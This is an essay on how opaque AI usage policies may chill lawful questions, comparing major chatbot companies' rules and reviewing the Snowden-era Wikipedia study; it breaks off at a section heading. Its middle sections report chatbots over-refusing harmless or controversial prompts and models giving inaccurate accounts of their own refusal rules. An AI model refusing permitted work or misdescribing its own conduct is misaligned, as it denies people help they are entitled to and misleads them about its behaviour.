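# Chilling effects of opaque AI usage policies and the case for publishing them

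## What a chilling effect is and which parts of a usage policy can be hidden

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or inquiry because they fear being punished or watched. The idea comes from American free speech law and now applies to AI chatbots too. Chatbot companies set usage policies, which are rules on what people may use their products for. They look for breaches with human reviewers and classifiers (automated systems that sort requests or answers into allowed and restricted), and they may respond by blocking an answer, closing an account or telling the police. People disagree about how much of this the companies should publish, since openness might reassure people with lawful questions but also teach others how to evade the rules.

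A toxicology student may want to ask a chatbot what dose of colchicine, a gout drug, is fatal and why the symptoms take hours to appear. The question is lawful and textbooks answer it, but a poisoner could ask it too, so it is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The student may wonder whether a classifier will flag the question, who will read it afterwards, and whether they could lose an account full of coursework. If these worries stop the student from asking, that is a chilling effect, even though nobody forbade the question.

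### From vague statutes to conformity

According to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022), the legal scholar Paul Freund first used the term in a 1951 article, and the US Supreme Court took it up in cases about anti-communist laws. Vague statutes were a typical target. In Baggett v. Bullitt (1964), the Court struck down loyalty oaths that Washington state required of its employees (Free Speech Center at MTSU). In New York Times v. Sullivan, the same year, it reasoned that if critics of officials must prove every factual claim, they will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and hold back even true claims, because they doubt they can prove them or fear the expense of trying.

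Schauer (1978) set out the first full theory of chilling effects in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. He argued that rational people who know their conduct is lawful must still consider that a court may find otherwise, because rules are imprecise and the legal process makes mistakes. He distinguished this from the ordinary deterrence of unlawful conduct, which he called benign. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) still defines chilling effects by fear and uncertainty, and includes vague restrictions among the causes. Under Youn's (2013) definition, a First Amendment chilling effect starts with a governmental action. A chatbot company is not a government, so the theory's account of behaviour applies to usage policies but the legal remedy does not.

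Penney thinks that account of behaviour is mostly wrong, because people rarely know the law, often do not weigh costs and benefits, and in most studies respond only weakly to legal penalties. Penney sees a chilling effect as an act of conformity, in which someone who is unsure how to act looks for what others do or approve of, and does that. The classic evidence is an experiment from the 1930s in which Muzafer Sherif sat people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary and only appeared to move. Alone, people gave widely varying answers. In groups of three, answering aloud, they converged, and they kept to the group's figure when Sherif later tested them alone again. Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel similarly found that the more ambiguous a legal rule was, the more heavily people relied on social norms. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming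 Effect*, had already argued that surveillance makes people follow perceived group norms even when they are unaware of doing so. On this account, the toxicology student worries about looking like the sort of person who asks a chatbot about fatal doses, and does not estimate probabilities.

The two accounts are probably closer than Penney suggests, at least for chatbots. Much of the evidence against deterrence concerns crime, and a person with a motive for crime may be harder to deter than a student with a passing question. Penney also accepts that deterrence can work where enforcement is personal, swift and certain. A classifier that acts on a named account within seconds comes closer to those conditions than most statutes do. The analysis should therefore include fear of a penalty as well as the wish to seem normal.

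### Five things a company can publish or withhold

A company can be open about one part of its usage policy and silent about another, so calling the whole policy "opaque" is too imprecise. It helps to consider five parts separately.

| Part | What it is | What the student cannot know without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The statement of what the company forbids or restricts, including any list of sensitive categories | Whether poisons are a restricted subject at all |
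| Interpretation | Detailed guidance and examples that apply the rule to particular requests | Whether a question about fatal doses counts as study or as planning harm |
| Detection | The classifiers, thresholds and human review that find breaches | How often harmless questions trip the system, and whether a person reads them |
| Consequence | What happens after the system flags a request, from a blocked answer to a ban or a police report | Whether the worst case is a refusal or the loss of the account |
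| Notice | Telling the user, at the time, that the company restricted a request and why | Whether a thin answer reflects a restriction or the model's own limits |

A policy is opaque in any of the first four parts when a user cannot find out that part before asking. It is opaque in notice when the user cannot tell that a request is being restricted at the time it happens. This can happen if a company uses a fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The student gets a poor answer and may conclude that the chatbot is bad at toxicology.

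Justice Elena Kagan drew a similar division for threatening speech in Counterman v. Colorado (2023). Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect* quotes her as writing that a speaker may fear misjudging whether a statement is a threat, that the legal system will misjudge it, or legal costs "in any event". For a chatbot user, the first fear concerns the rule and its interpretation, the second concerns detection, and the third concerns the consequence. The third applies even to people who turn out to be right, because a user who wins an appeal against a ban has still gone without the account in the meantime.

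The case for secrecy also differs between parts of a policy. Learning which phrasings get past the classifier might help a poisoner a good deal, but learning how long a ban lasts would help little, so an argument for hiding thresholds doesn't justify hiding penalties.

### A rule for when people ask

The fear-of-penalty side of the theory fits in one line. Let b be the benefit of asking a question, p the chance of being flagged as the person believes it to be, and L the loss if that happens. The person asks if

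b > p × L.

The formal model comes from Kaplow (2011), *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. In it, an authority scrutinises some fraction of all acts and wrongly punishes some fraction of the harmless ones it looks at. People go ahead with a harmless act only if its benefit exceeds p times the size of the sanction, where p is the chance of scrutiny multiplied by the chance that a scrutinised harmless act is punished. If a classifier screens every message, the chance of scrutiny is 1, so the true p is the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the system flags. People in Kaplow's model act on the true probabilities, but chatbot users act on what they believe p to be, which can be far from the true value when the policy is opaque.

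Suppose 1,000 people each have one lawful question. Each would gain b = 1 from the answer and lose L = 50 from a flag, so each is willing to ask if the probability of a flag, p, is below 1/50, or 2%. The true p is 0.5%, which makes the expected loss from asking 0.25, so everyone who knew this would ask. But 300 of them believe that p is 3%. They don't ask, because they expect a loss of 1.5 and a benefit of only 1. Each gives up an expected net gain of 0.75, or 225 for the group. If the company publishes the true figure and they believe it, all 300 will ask. The expected number of false positives then rises from 3.5 to 5, because more people are asking. Kaplow notes a related effect in adjudication, where reducing chilling brings more harmless conduct into the system.

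Publication can also increase the chilling effect. If the true p is 3% but all 1,000 users think it is zero, they all ask, about 30 of them lose 50 each, and the total loss of 1,500 exceeds the total benefit of 1,000. When the company publishes the figure, everyone stops asking, and the number of forgone lawful questions rises from zero to 1,000. The users are better off knowing the figure, given the policy they face. A more accurate classifier or a milder penalty would bring them back. If L fell from 50 to 20, each user's expected loss would be 0.6, and all of them would ask again.

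Publication corrects both overestimates and underestimates, so whether it reduces chilling depends on how the true figures compare with what people had assumed. The same announcement can encourage some people to ask and deter others. A professional whose work depends on the account might put L at 500, and so would ask only if p were below 0.2%. If that person had guessed 0.1%, learning that the true figure is 0.5% would stop them from asking, even though the same news brings back the 300. Publishing the list of penalties can also change beliefs about L in either direction. A user who imagined a police report when the company only blocks the answer will be relieved to read the list, but a user who had imagined only a blocked answer may not be.

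Penney quotes the legal scholar Dru Stevenson as saying that when sanctions seem unknowable as well as unknown, some people become too cautious and others too careless. A company that hides its thresholds can expect both kinds of user, and it may hear little from the cautious ones because they never sent the messages they were worried about.

The calculation must also include harmful requests. In Kaplow's model, requiring less evidence before punishing deters more harmful acts but also chills more harmless ones. The best evidence threshold depends on how common each kind of act is, how many people are close to changing their minds, and how much harm is at stake. The more often people have harmless reasons to act, the stronger the evidence the authority should require. If nearly everyone who asks about colchicine is a student, a nurse or a novelist, that favours a classifier that flags few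 of them, though a large enough harm favours flagging more.

### Being watched and being unsure

The rule doesn't account for people who dislike having a stranger or a machine read their questions, whatever happens afterwards. According to Penney, surveillance can have a chilling effect even when nothing about it is ambiguous, and uncertainty magnifies that effect. The introduction to Penney's 2025 book, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, lists observation and uncertainty as separate factors, along with how personal the threat is and how much power is behind it, and describes them as compounding.

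Extending the rule slightly shows why the separation matters. Let w be the burden of being watched, which a user bears on every question, flagged or not. The user now asks only if b > w + p × L. With w = 0.9 and the earlier figures (b = 1, L = 50 and a true p of 0.5%), the right-hand side is 1.15, so the user stays silent even with full knowledge of the policy. Publishing the threshold therefore cannot help, but less monitoring might.

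Publication could even raise w. Penney draws on social psychologist Robert Cialdini's finding that a norm influences people more when something draws their attention to it. A page explaining how reviewers read flagged conversations also reminds users that reviewers read conversations. Notice corrects a user's beliefs about p and L, but it could also chill users because it addresses one person about one request, and Penney predicts that personal directives chill more than general rules. Penney was writing about law and surveillance in general, so these predictions would still need to be tested for chatbots.

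### What evidence would have to show

To show that an opaque usage policy has a chilling effect, a study must first establish that people gave up something lawful, not just that they worried. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health raised the possibility that information on abortion and contraception could be censored in different states. They also used the chatbots actively, and sometimes preferred them to healthcare professionals. This is good evidence that women worry about sensitive questions, but weak evidence that they avoid asking them. A fall in the number of questions is also ambiguous. Some of the missing questions may have come from poisoners, and deterring poisoners is what Schauer calls benign deterrence. Others may have come from students who took their questions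 to a library instead, and so lost only convenience.

The second requirement is a cause. Kendrick (2013) points out in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* that every claim of chilling rests on a prediction of what speakers would do under conditions that do not exist. Kendrick accepts that the effect is real but doubts that anyone can measure it precisely enough to choose between legal rules. Penney, interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, describes the same difficulty with surveys, in which researchers have to ask people what they would have said or done without the threat. Penney argues that traffic data from large websites has eased this difficulty.

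A lawyer can cite decisions striking down speech laws to argue that vague rules are dangerous, but those decisions don't measure how much speech such rules suppress. *Chill* (2026), an article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that American courts strike down vague and overbroad speech laws without requiring proof that anyone kept quiet. Yet in Laird v. Tatum and Clapper v. Amnesty International, the Supreme Court refused to hear people who said that surveillance had silenced them.

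The last requirement, and the one studies most easily miss, is that the cause must be opacity, not the monitoring itself. Studies of Wikipedia reading and Google searches after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures, including *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), compare behaviour before and after people learned of government surveillance, so they cannot separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being unsure. A cleaner test would monitor two groups of chatbot users in the same way and tell only one of them the rules, thresholds and penalties. If the informed group asked more lawful questions, opacity had been deterring some of them. If it asked fewer, the disclosed figures were worse than people had assumed. A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret, because users might not have believed the figures, or the effects of reassuring some users and alarming others might have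 cancelled out. The test would therefore also have to record what each person believed about p and L beforehand.

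## What AI companies publish about their rules and what they leave out

AI companies' usage rules are easy to find, but the companies publish much less about what happens to someone who appears to break them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey by a research centre that studies large general-purpose AI models, traces the practice of publishing these rules to 2022, when OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended it. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, seven companies shared their policies on preventing misuse.

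### Weapons and surveillance

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, cover weapons in a single line. The line bans developing, procuring or using them, and mentions conventional weapons and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). It gives no examples and makes no exception for study. The toxicology student who wants to ask about fatal doses of colchicine can see that weapons are restricted, but has to guess whether the ban covers curiosity about a poison.

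Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has six entries on weapons. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from the document-tracking service ConductAtlas. One entry bans modifying a chemical agent to make it more lethal or harder to detect. Almost all the verbs in the entries are about making, handling or acquiring something, so a careful reader would conclude that learning how colchicine kills is allowed, though Anthropic doesn't say so. The policy's section on hacking exempts security research that the system's owner has authorised, and its section on surveillance exempts journalism and anonymised analysis. The weapons section has no similar exemption, and a nervous student might take that to mean the colchicine question is banned.

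Both companies give detailed rules on surveillance. OpenAI bans facial recognition databases built without consent, real-time biometric identification in public spaces, social scoring, most inference of emotions at work or school, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime based only on their traits. Any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use needs OpenAI's approval. Anthropic has nine entries on surveillance, from predictive policing to identifying content for a government to censor.

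More detail doesn't always make a rule clear, though. Anthropic permits journalism only if it doesn't serve purposes prohibited in the same section, which include tracking a person's movements or associations without consent. A reporter piecing together a minister's private flights from public records could read both rules and still not know whether the work is allowed.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to the rules of Google, xAI and DeepSeek. It sorts the terms of five providers, collected in November 2025, into a table of 15 categories. The table shows rules on weapons, and on surveillance and criminal justice, only for Anthropic and OpenAI. A blank entry doesn't mean a company permits the use, because all five ban illegal activities. Google also has a clause about tracking people without consent, though the table shows nothing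 for it under surveillance. Google's rules were also hard to locate. Davidson and colleagues found a general policy for its generative AI products but no separate one for its chatbot, Gemini.

DeepSeek also differs in that anyone can download its models and run them privately. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, report that DeepSeek includes use restrictions in the licence for its main models. Its distilled models, smaller models trained on a larger model's output, carry the permissive MIT licence along with the terms of whatever model they were built on. Developers who release a model this way often have no practical way to monitor its use, so a student who runs one at home may be subject to a rule but has little reason to fear being flagged. Of the 500 models most downloaded from the hosting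 site Hugging Face in January 2026, only 106 had documentation that mentioned a usage policy.

### What happens after a flag

OpenAI tells users that it monitors for breaches, with privacy safeguards and "clear review processes", but describes neither in its policy. Someone who breaks the rules may lose access or face "other penalties", and can appeal. Anthropic names the team responsible, Safeguards, and lists the penalties: a warning, throttled or limited access, suspension, or termination. Both companies report child sexual abuse material to outside bodies. Neither policy gives a false positive rate or explains how many flags lead to a ban or when the company would tell the police about a user who seemed violent. A reader learns roughly what L could be in the earlier rule for when people ask, but almost nothing about p.

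The most helpful sentence in Anthropic's policy explains that its real-time safeguards may block or limit an answer, and that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. This is reassuring for a student whose question about colchicine is blocked, since the block need not count against them. It also means that the classifiers can catch requests the rule allows, so nobody can work out the chance of a block by reading the rule. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. A hospital toxicologist might well qualify, but a second-year student would probably find it harder.

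The two policies cover notice to users least, and neither includes a promise to tell users about a restriction. This began to matter in practice when Anthropic placed both visible and hidden limits on its model Claude Fable 5.

A user could test what is allowed by experimenting, but the policies make that risky too. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, and Anthropic prohibits intentionally bypassing its guardrails without authorisation. An honest question close to the limits presumably doesn't break these rules. But people naturally respond to a mistaken refusal by rewording the question and trying again, and someone who has read these clauses might hesitate to do so.

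Some rules are also set outside the published policies. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with governments. In 2024, Stanford CRFM found it unclear how such agreements changed the policies. OpenAI now publishes the factors it weighs when deciding on exceptions, including the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, but outsiders still can't tell from the policy what a particular agency may do.

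### How the companies score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two team members scored every indicator independently, and the companies could respond before publication. Five indicators concern usage policies and measure whether the developer discloses who may use the model, which uses it permits, restricts or prohibits, how it enforces the policy, statistics on enforcement, and any differences between regions.

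All 13 companies passed on users and uses. Those two indicators make up 40% of the usage policy score, so the totals show how much each company disclosed about the remaining three. Meta scored 40% and therefore passed on none of them. OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and Mistral, at 60%, each passed on one. Google, Amazon, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer passed on two, and only Anthropic passed on all three. Set beside the comparison by Davidson and colleagues and the current policy texts, the results for the five chatbot companies look like this:

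| Company | Weapons rule | Surveillance rule | Categories covered in November 2025 (of 15) | Usage policy indicators passed in 2025 (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six entries | Nine entries, with exceptions | 15 | 5 |
| OpenAI | One line | Several specific bans, plus approval for state uses | 13 | 3 |
| Google | No separate category | One clause on tracking without consent | 10 | 4 |
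| DeepSeek | No separate category | No separate category | 8 | 3 |
| xAI | No separate category | No separate category | 7 | 3 |

These results are fairly good by the industry's standards. The average on usage policies was 69%, while the average across the whole Index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. But a company can score well without doing much to reassure a worried user. OpenAI's single line on weapons and Anthropic's six entries would earn the same point for disclosing prohibited uses. Enforcement statistics may not help much either. For example, users can't estimate p from a count of banned accounts unless the company also publishes its false positive rate.

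Wan and colleagues also found that OpenAI was disclosing less than before. In 2024, it had pointed to a description of its enforcement in the GPT-4 documentation. According to that description, human reviewers worked alongside automated classifiers, and OpenAI might warn, temporarily suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who "repeatedly" sent violating prompts. The equivalent document for o3, its 2025 model, contained little beyond a remark that the model can refuse to call the image generator. The word "repeatedly" had implied that users would not normally lose an account over one bad flag. Fear of losing an account that way is the fear most likely to stop the toxicology student from asking even one lawful question.

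Earlier editions of the Index included indicators for whether companies justified enforcement decisions to users and let them appeal. The 2025 edition replaced those indicators with the ones on enforcement statistics and regional differences, so a company can now get full marks on its usage policy without telling users why it blocked them.

### Grey areas for researchers

Davidson and colleagues found that even researchers, who have more reason than most people to read the terms, have to guess what they mean. The terms tend to be very specific in one place and vague or contradictory in another, and companies revise them at irregular intervals. Davidson and colleagues identify difficulties in security research, computational social science and psychological studies.

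OpenAI's policy uses the word "never" in its ban on predicting criminal behaviour from personal traits or profiling, and it makes no exception for research. A criminologist who wants to show that such predictions are biased would have to generate some first. OpenAI also bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which raises a similar problem for a social scientist who uses a model to sort public posts by their authors' likely politics. Anthropic's current policy helps the social scientist a little, since it allows aggregated or anonymised analysis. It also allows security testing with the system owner's permission.

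Marketing adds to the confusion. OpenAI's service terms state that its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and announced that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Anthropic, which treats healthcare as a high-risk use, started promoting Claude for Healthcare the same month. The advertising and the terms give people different impressions of which uses are welcome, though they may not strictly contradict each other, because a company can invite health questions and still refuse responsibility for a diagnosis.

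Davidson and colleagues studied documents and did not ask researchers whether they had dropped projects. They found the conditions under which Schauer would expect a chilling effect but did not measure its size. They also point out that most people never read terms, which limits how much a clearer policy page could do by itself. A short message at the moment of refusal would probably reach more people.

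### Asking a chatbot for its own rules

Many users who want to know which requests a chatbot will answer simply ask it. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) tested how reliable that is for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. For each of 45 categories of potentially harmful request, Mittal asked each model five questions about its policy: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether phrasing matters, and how it would summarize the rule in one sentence. A judge model then classified the stated rule as absolute (always refuse), conditional (comply in named circumstances), adaptive (conditions and phrasing both matter) or opaque (too vague to test).

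Mittal then started fresh conversations with the same models, gave them prompts from three public test sets, and recorded whether they refused, for a total of 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of testable prompts on which a model did what its stated rule predicted, averaged over categories.

| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Categories with no testable rule | Consistency score |
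|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the most common failure, a model's stated rule was to always refuse, but it complied anyway. DeepSeek's stated rule against religious proselytising was absolute, yet it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked, and it complied with all ten prompts in that category. Writing such a post is lawful in most places. A believer who had checked with the model first would have been told no and might never have made the request. On this evidence, asking some chatbots for their rules would lead users to overestimate p.

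o4-mini kept to its stated rules more often than the others but would not describe a rule in 13 of the 45 categories. Asked about its policy on hate speech and discrimination, it replied only that it couldn't share that. The true number may be higher, because a second judge model classed 13 more of its rules as opaque. The four models also disagreed with one another, and gave the same type of rule in only five categories, so experience with one chatbot is a poor guide to another.

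The results call for caution. The questions required precise commitments, which may have led the models to state stricter rules than they would have unprompted. The main judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was one of the four models tested, though GPT-4o's classifications matched its own in 156 of 180 cases. All the recorded violations came from clearly harmful prompts, so the consistency scores are weak evidence of how the models treat students and novelists. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

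For lawful questions, Mittal's results on harmless prompts that sound toxic, chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, are more relevant. Llama refused 30% of them, GPT-4.1 48%, DeepSeek 87% and o4-mini 100%. The models would refuse far fewer ordinary questions, and some of these refusals may have come from the filter on Microsoft's Azure service, which Mittal used to reach the models, because the audit counted filtered prompts as refusals. Still, p can differ widely between models for someone whose question merely sounds bad, and none of the usage policies described above would reveal that difference.

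### The free speech objection and the case for broad rules

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, argue that AI companies' rules are too broad. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), they compared the policies of six chatbots with international human rights law, which requires restrictions on speech to be clear, necessary and proportionate. They concluded that the companies' rules on hate speech and misinformation failed this standard. They also tried 140 prompts on controversial subjects. None asked for hate speech, but the chatbots refused 40%. Every chatbot refused to write a post against transgender women competing in women's tournaments, while most would write one in favour. Their 2025 report, *That Violates My Policies*, examines national AI laws alongside company policies.

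Human rights law binds states, and companies adopt its standards only by choice. The refusals also don't prove that the policies' wording caused them, since training can make a model refuse too readily whatever the published rule is. But the complaint about wording still applies to some current text. Anthropic bans creating or spreading false or misleading information on medical, health or scientific matters, without requiring any intent to deceive or likely harm. Its stated exception for parody, satire and fiction appears under a different entry, on impersonation. A novelist inventing a quack doctor's sales pitch would surely be fine in practice, but has to rely on Anthropic's good sense. OpenAI's shorter policy has no equivalent entry, and instead bans deceit, fraud and election interference. A longer policy can therefore be clearer about weapons and still restrict a broader range of speech.

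The companies give practical reasons for how they write their rules. Since October 2025 OpenAI has used one set of policies for all its products, so the same wording must cover both a teenager's homework and a bank's software. OpenAI describes the rules as a reasonable bar that doesn't replace the law or professional duties, and reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect people. Anthropic expects to revise its policy as it learns of unanticipated risks. A general rule covers unforeseen misuse that a closed list would have to be rewritten to include.

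Both companies describe changes to their policies as making the rules clearer. The stated aim of Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) was to provide greater clarity and detail, partly in response to users. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents several of its changes as clarifications, including those on training rival models and protecting children.

According to OpenAI's changelog, developers had to register their applications with the company until November 2022, and for part of that time they needed its approval before launch. This was slow, but a developer with a borderline idea could get an answer in advance. OpenAI then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. This made it much easier to start building, but it meant developers learned about some limits only after crossing them.

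The case for broad wording seems sound for the rule itself, but it doesn't extend to how a company interprets the rule. A company could keep a one-line ban on weapons and add a page of examples, including a request for the fatal dose of a common drug, while reserving the right to act on cases the examples miss. Examples carry some risk, since someone could disguise a prohibited request as a permitted one, but many of the likely examples concern information already in textbooks.

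### What European law requires

If the European Union's Digital Services Act applied fully to chatbots, it would require AI companies to explain much of what they leave out about their rules. The EU designed the law for social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and adopted it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

Article 14 applies to all "intermediary services", which are search engines and services that transmit or store information for their users. Their terms must explain, in clear and unambiguous language, any restrictions on what users provide and the procedures and tools used for moderation, including algorithmic decisions and human review. Providers must also enforce those restrictions with due regard for freedom of expression. The terms would have to state the rule and outline how violations are detected, but the article does not require them to give a classifier's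 threshold or error rate.

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. They must give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote the user's content, or suspend or end the user's service or account, because the content was illegal or broke their terms. The statement must include the facts, whether the provider used automated means, which law or term it relied on and why, and how the user can contest the decision.

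A chatbot fits these definitions awkwardly, because its answers come from the company's own model and not from another user. Some features fit better, such as web search, which resembles using a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025. That is far above the 45 million at which the Act's heaviest duties can begin, but Articles 14 and 17 don't depend on size. When users publish customised chatbots or share conversations by link, the company stores and displays what they provided, which looks like hosting. Saved chat histories and uploaded files arguably count as hosting too.

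Suppose the student lives in the EU and a chatbot company closes their account over the colchicine question. If the company hosts their saved conversations, Article 17 gives them a good claim to a statement of reasons. If the company only refuses to answer, their claim is weak, because it has withheld its own model's output and left the student's message in place. If it silently switches them to a weaker model, the strength of their claim is somewhere in between. The article covers suspending a service "in part", and a lawyer could argue that the switch does this, but the student would first have to find out about it.

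## Wikipedia reading and Google searches after the Snowden disclosures

A company's documents can show why someone might hesitate to ask a question, but not whether anyone stayed silent. The best-known evidence that people give up lawful reading predates chatbots and concerns government surveillance. On 6 June 2013, the Guardian and the Washington Post published classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from nine internet companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple. The press also reported that a secret court had ordered phone companies to hand over records of all their customers' calls.

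The disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changed public knowledge of the surveillance at a known moment. The surveillance itself was already under way, and the NSA's slides dated Google's participation from January 2009. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 87% of American adults had heard at least a little about the monitoring. Researchers could compare what people read before and after the disclosures to see whether they had started avoiding subjects that might look suspicious.

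Surveys are a weaker way to measure chilling effects. In one by the writers' organisation PEN America, 28% of writers reported curtailing or avoiding some online activities for fear of surveillance, but Penney points out that people tend to express more concern about privacy than they act on. Surveys may also understate the effect, because people who fear the government may not want to say so to a stranger. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 71% believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use, yet 89% said they had not changed what they did online.

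### Penney's 48 Wikipedia articles

Penney chose subjects that nervous readers might avoid from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The list's terrorism category includes "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". Penney matched the keywords in this category to 48 English Wikipedia articles, leaving out a few such as "plot", which had no article, and "target", which could have referred to too many articles. The 48 articles drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Each page load counts as a view, so the number of readers is unknown.

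Penney also asked 415 people, recruited online, four questions about the topics. One was how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average answer was 2.62, which Penney takes as a sign that people would avoid the topics. It was the highest average of the four questions, but it is below the midpoint of 3, so the typical rater leaned slightly against avoiding a topic, and surveillance probably deterred only a minority, if anyone.

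The simplest test compares averages. The 48 articles together drew 2,775,709 views a month before June 2013 and 2,249,095 a month afterwards. Penney reports this as a fall of about 19.5%, although the two averages work out at 19.0%. A comparison like this can mislead if readership was already rising or falling, so Penney also used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend line before an event and another after it:

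views in month t = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × (after) + β3 × (months since June 2013) + error

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. The coefficient β0 is the starting level, β1 is the monthly growth before the disclosures, β2 is the immediate jump or drop, and β3 is the change in monthly growth afterward. A brief scare would produce a negative β2 and then a recovery, while a lasting chilling effect would produce a drop with no recovery, or a continuing decline.

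For all 48 articles, β2, the immediate change in monthly views, was a drop of 995,085, about 34% of the total for May 2013. The growth rate did not change significantly, and views kept rising slowly from the lower level. However, views spiked in November 2012 and July 2014, when Israel and Hamas fought in Gaza. The article on Hamas drew 928,533 and 1,220,490 views in those months, against an average of 71,912 in the others. July 2014 was the second-to-last month of the series, and a spike so near the end can tilt the whole trend line upwards.

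Penney therefore ran the analysis again without the Hamas article. The immediate drop shrank to 24%, but the long-run trend changed from growth of 41,421 views a month to a decline of 26,092. Removing the article is reasonable because a war explains its traffic better than NSA surveillance does, and Penney reports the results both ways. But the evidence for a long-term chilling effect depends on excluding that one article out of 48.

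Penney suggests two explanations for the Hamas spikes. The wars may have made people so curious that they stopped worrying about surveillance, or attracted unusual readers who had never worried about it. The first explanation is a rise in b, the benefit of the answer, in the earlier rule for when people ask. The data can't show which explanation is right, but either would mean that the totals can hide a chilling effect on a subject when it is in the news.

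### The comparison articles

The drop of just under 25% in reading about terrorism could partly reflect people reading less of everything. Views across English Wikipedia also fell by 15% in June 2013, though they then resumed growing. Penney subtracts this overall fall and attributes the remaining 10 percentage points or so to surveillance. That remainder is the most useful single figure in the study, and it is much smaller than the figures newspapers reported.

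For a closer comparison, Penney narrowed the terrorism group to the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive, again leaving out one with an extreme month, and compared them with articles from other categories of the same Homeland Security list. One group covered domestic security, including the article on the Department of Homeland Security, and another covered infrastructure, including "Bridge" and "Port authority". Penney reasoned that these articles would attract similar readers without making them nervous.

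| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | Slow growth, as before |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | Growth turned into decline |
| 30 most sensitive on terrorism | 26% | Growth turned into decline |
| 23 on domestic security | 19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
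| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Continued growth |

The infrastructure articles support Penney's case well. The domestic security articles support it less clearly, because a drop of 19% is not far from 26%. When Penney corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the one before, the gap widened to 7% against 25%. A result that changes this much after a technical adjustment isn't very firm. Penney also fitted a separate model to each group and compared the outcomes. A single model that tested the gap between the groups would have been more convincing. With 32 monthly totals per group, a sizeable drop can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

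The choice of comparison topics could bias the result either way. News about surveillance may have sent people to articles about security agencies, hiding a fall in traffic there. Or a few readers may have found those articles worrying too, and then the comparison understates the effect on terrorism articles. Penney anticipated some of this and, for example, left out an agency with "Explosives" in its name. A further group of 26 very popular articles, including those on Google and *Breaking Bad*, showed no significant change, but their readers probably have little in common with people who look up dirty bombs.

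### Why reports give both 20% and nearly 30%

Press reports of the study give the fall in views as about 20% or nearly 30%. Both figures come from the preprint that Penney posted in late April 2016, months before the final text. The 20% is the difference between average monthly views before and after June 2013. The nearly 30% is the immediate drop, β2, estimated in the preprint at 853,586 views, or 29% of the May 2013 total.

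An immediate drop in views and the change in average views can differ widely when a trend is rising. Suppose an article gets 100 views in its first month and gains 10 every month, reaching 190 in the tenth. It should get 200 in the eleventh, but a scare cuts this to 130, an immediate drop of 35%. Views then grow by 10 a month again and reach 220 in the twentieth. The average for the second ten months is 175, up from 145 for the first ten, so someone who looked only at averages would conclude that readership had grown.

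The published paper reports a larger immediate drop in views of the same 48 Wikipedia articles than the preprint does, 34% instead of 29%. This is probably because the preprint's model controlled for total Wikipedia traffic, while the published version deals with that traffic separately. The larger figures include the general fall in Wikipedia reading. The Intercept (2016) cited the research as proof that mass surveillance "crushes free expression and free thought", which is far too strong a claim for an effect of around 10 percentage points on a few dozen articles.

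### Marthews and Tucker's 282 Google searches

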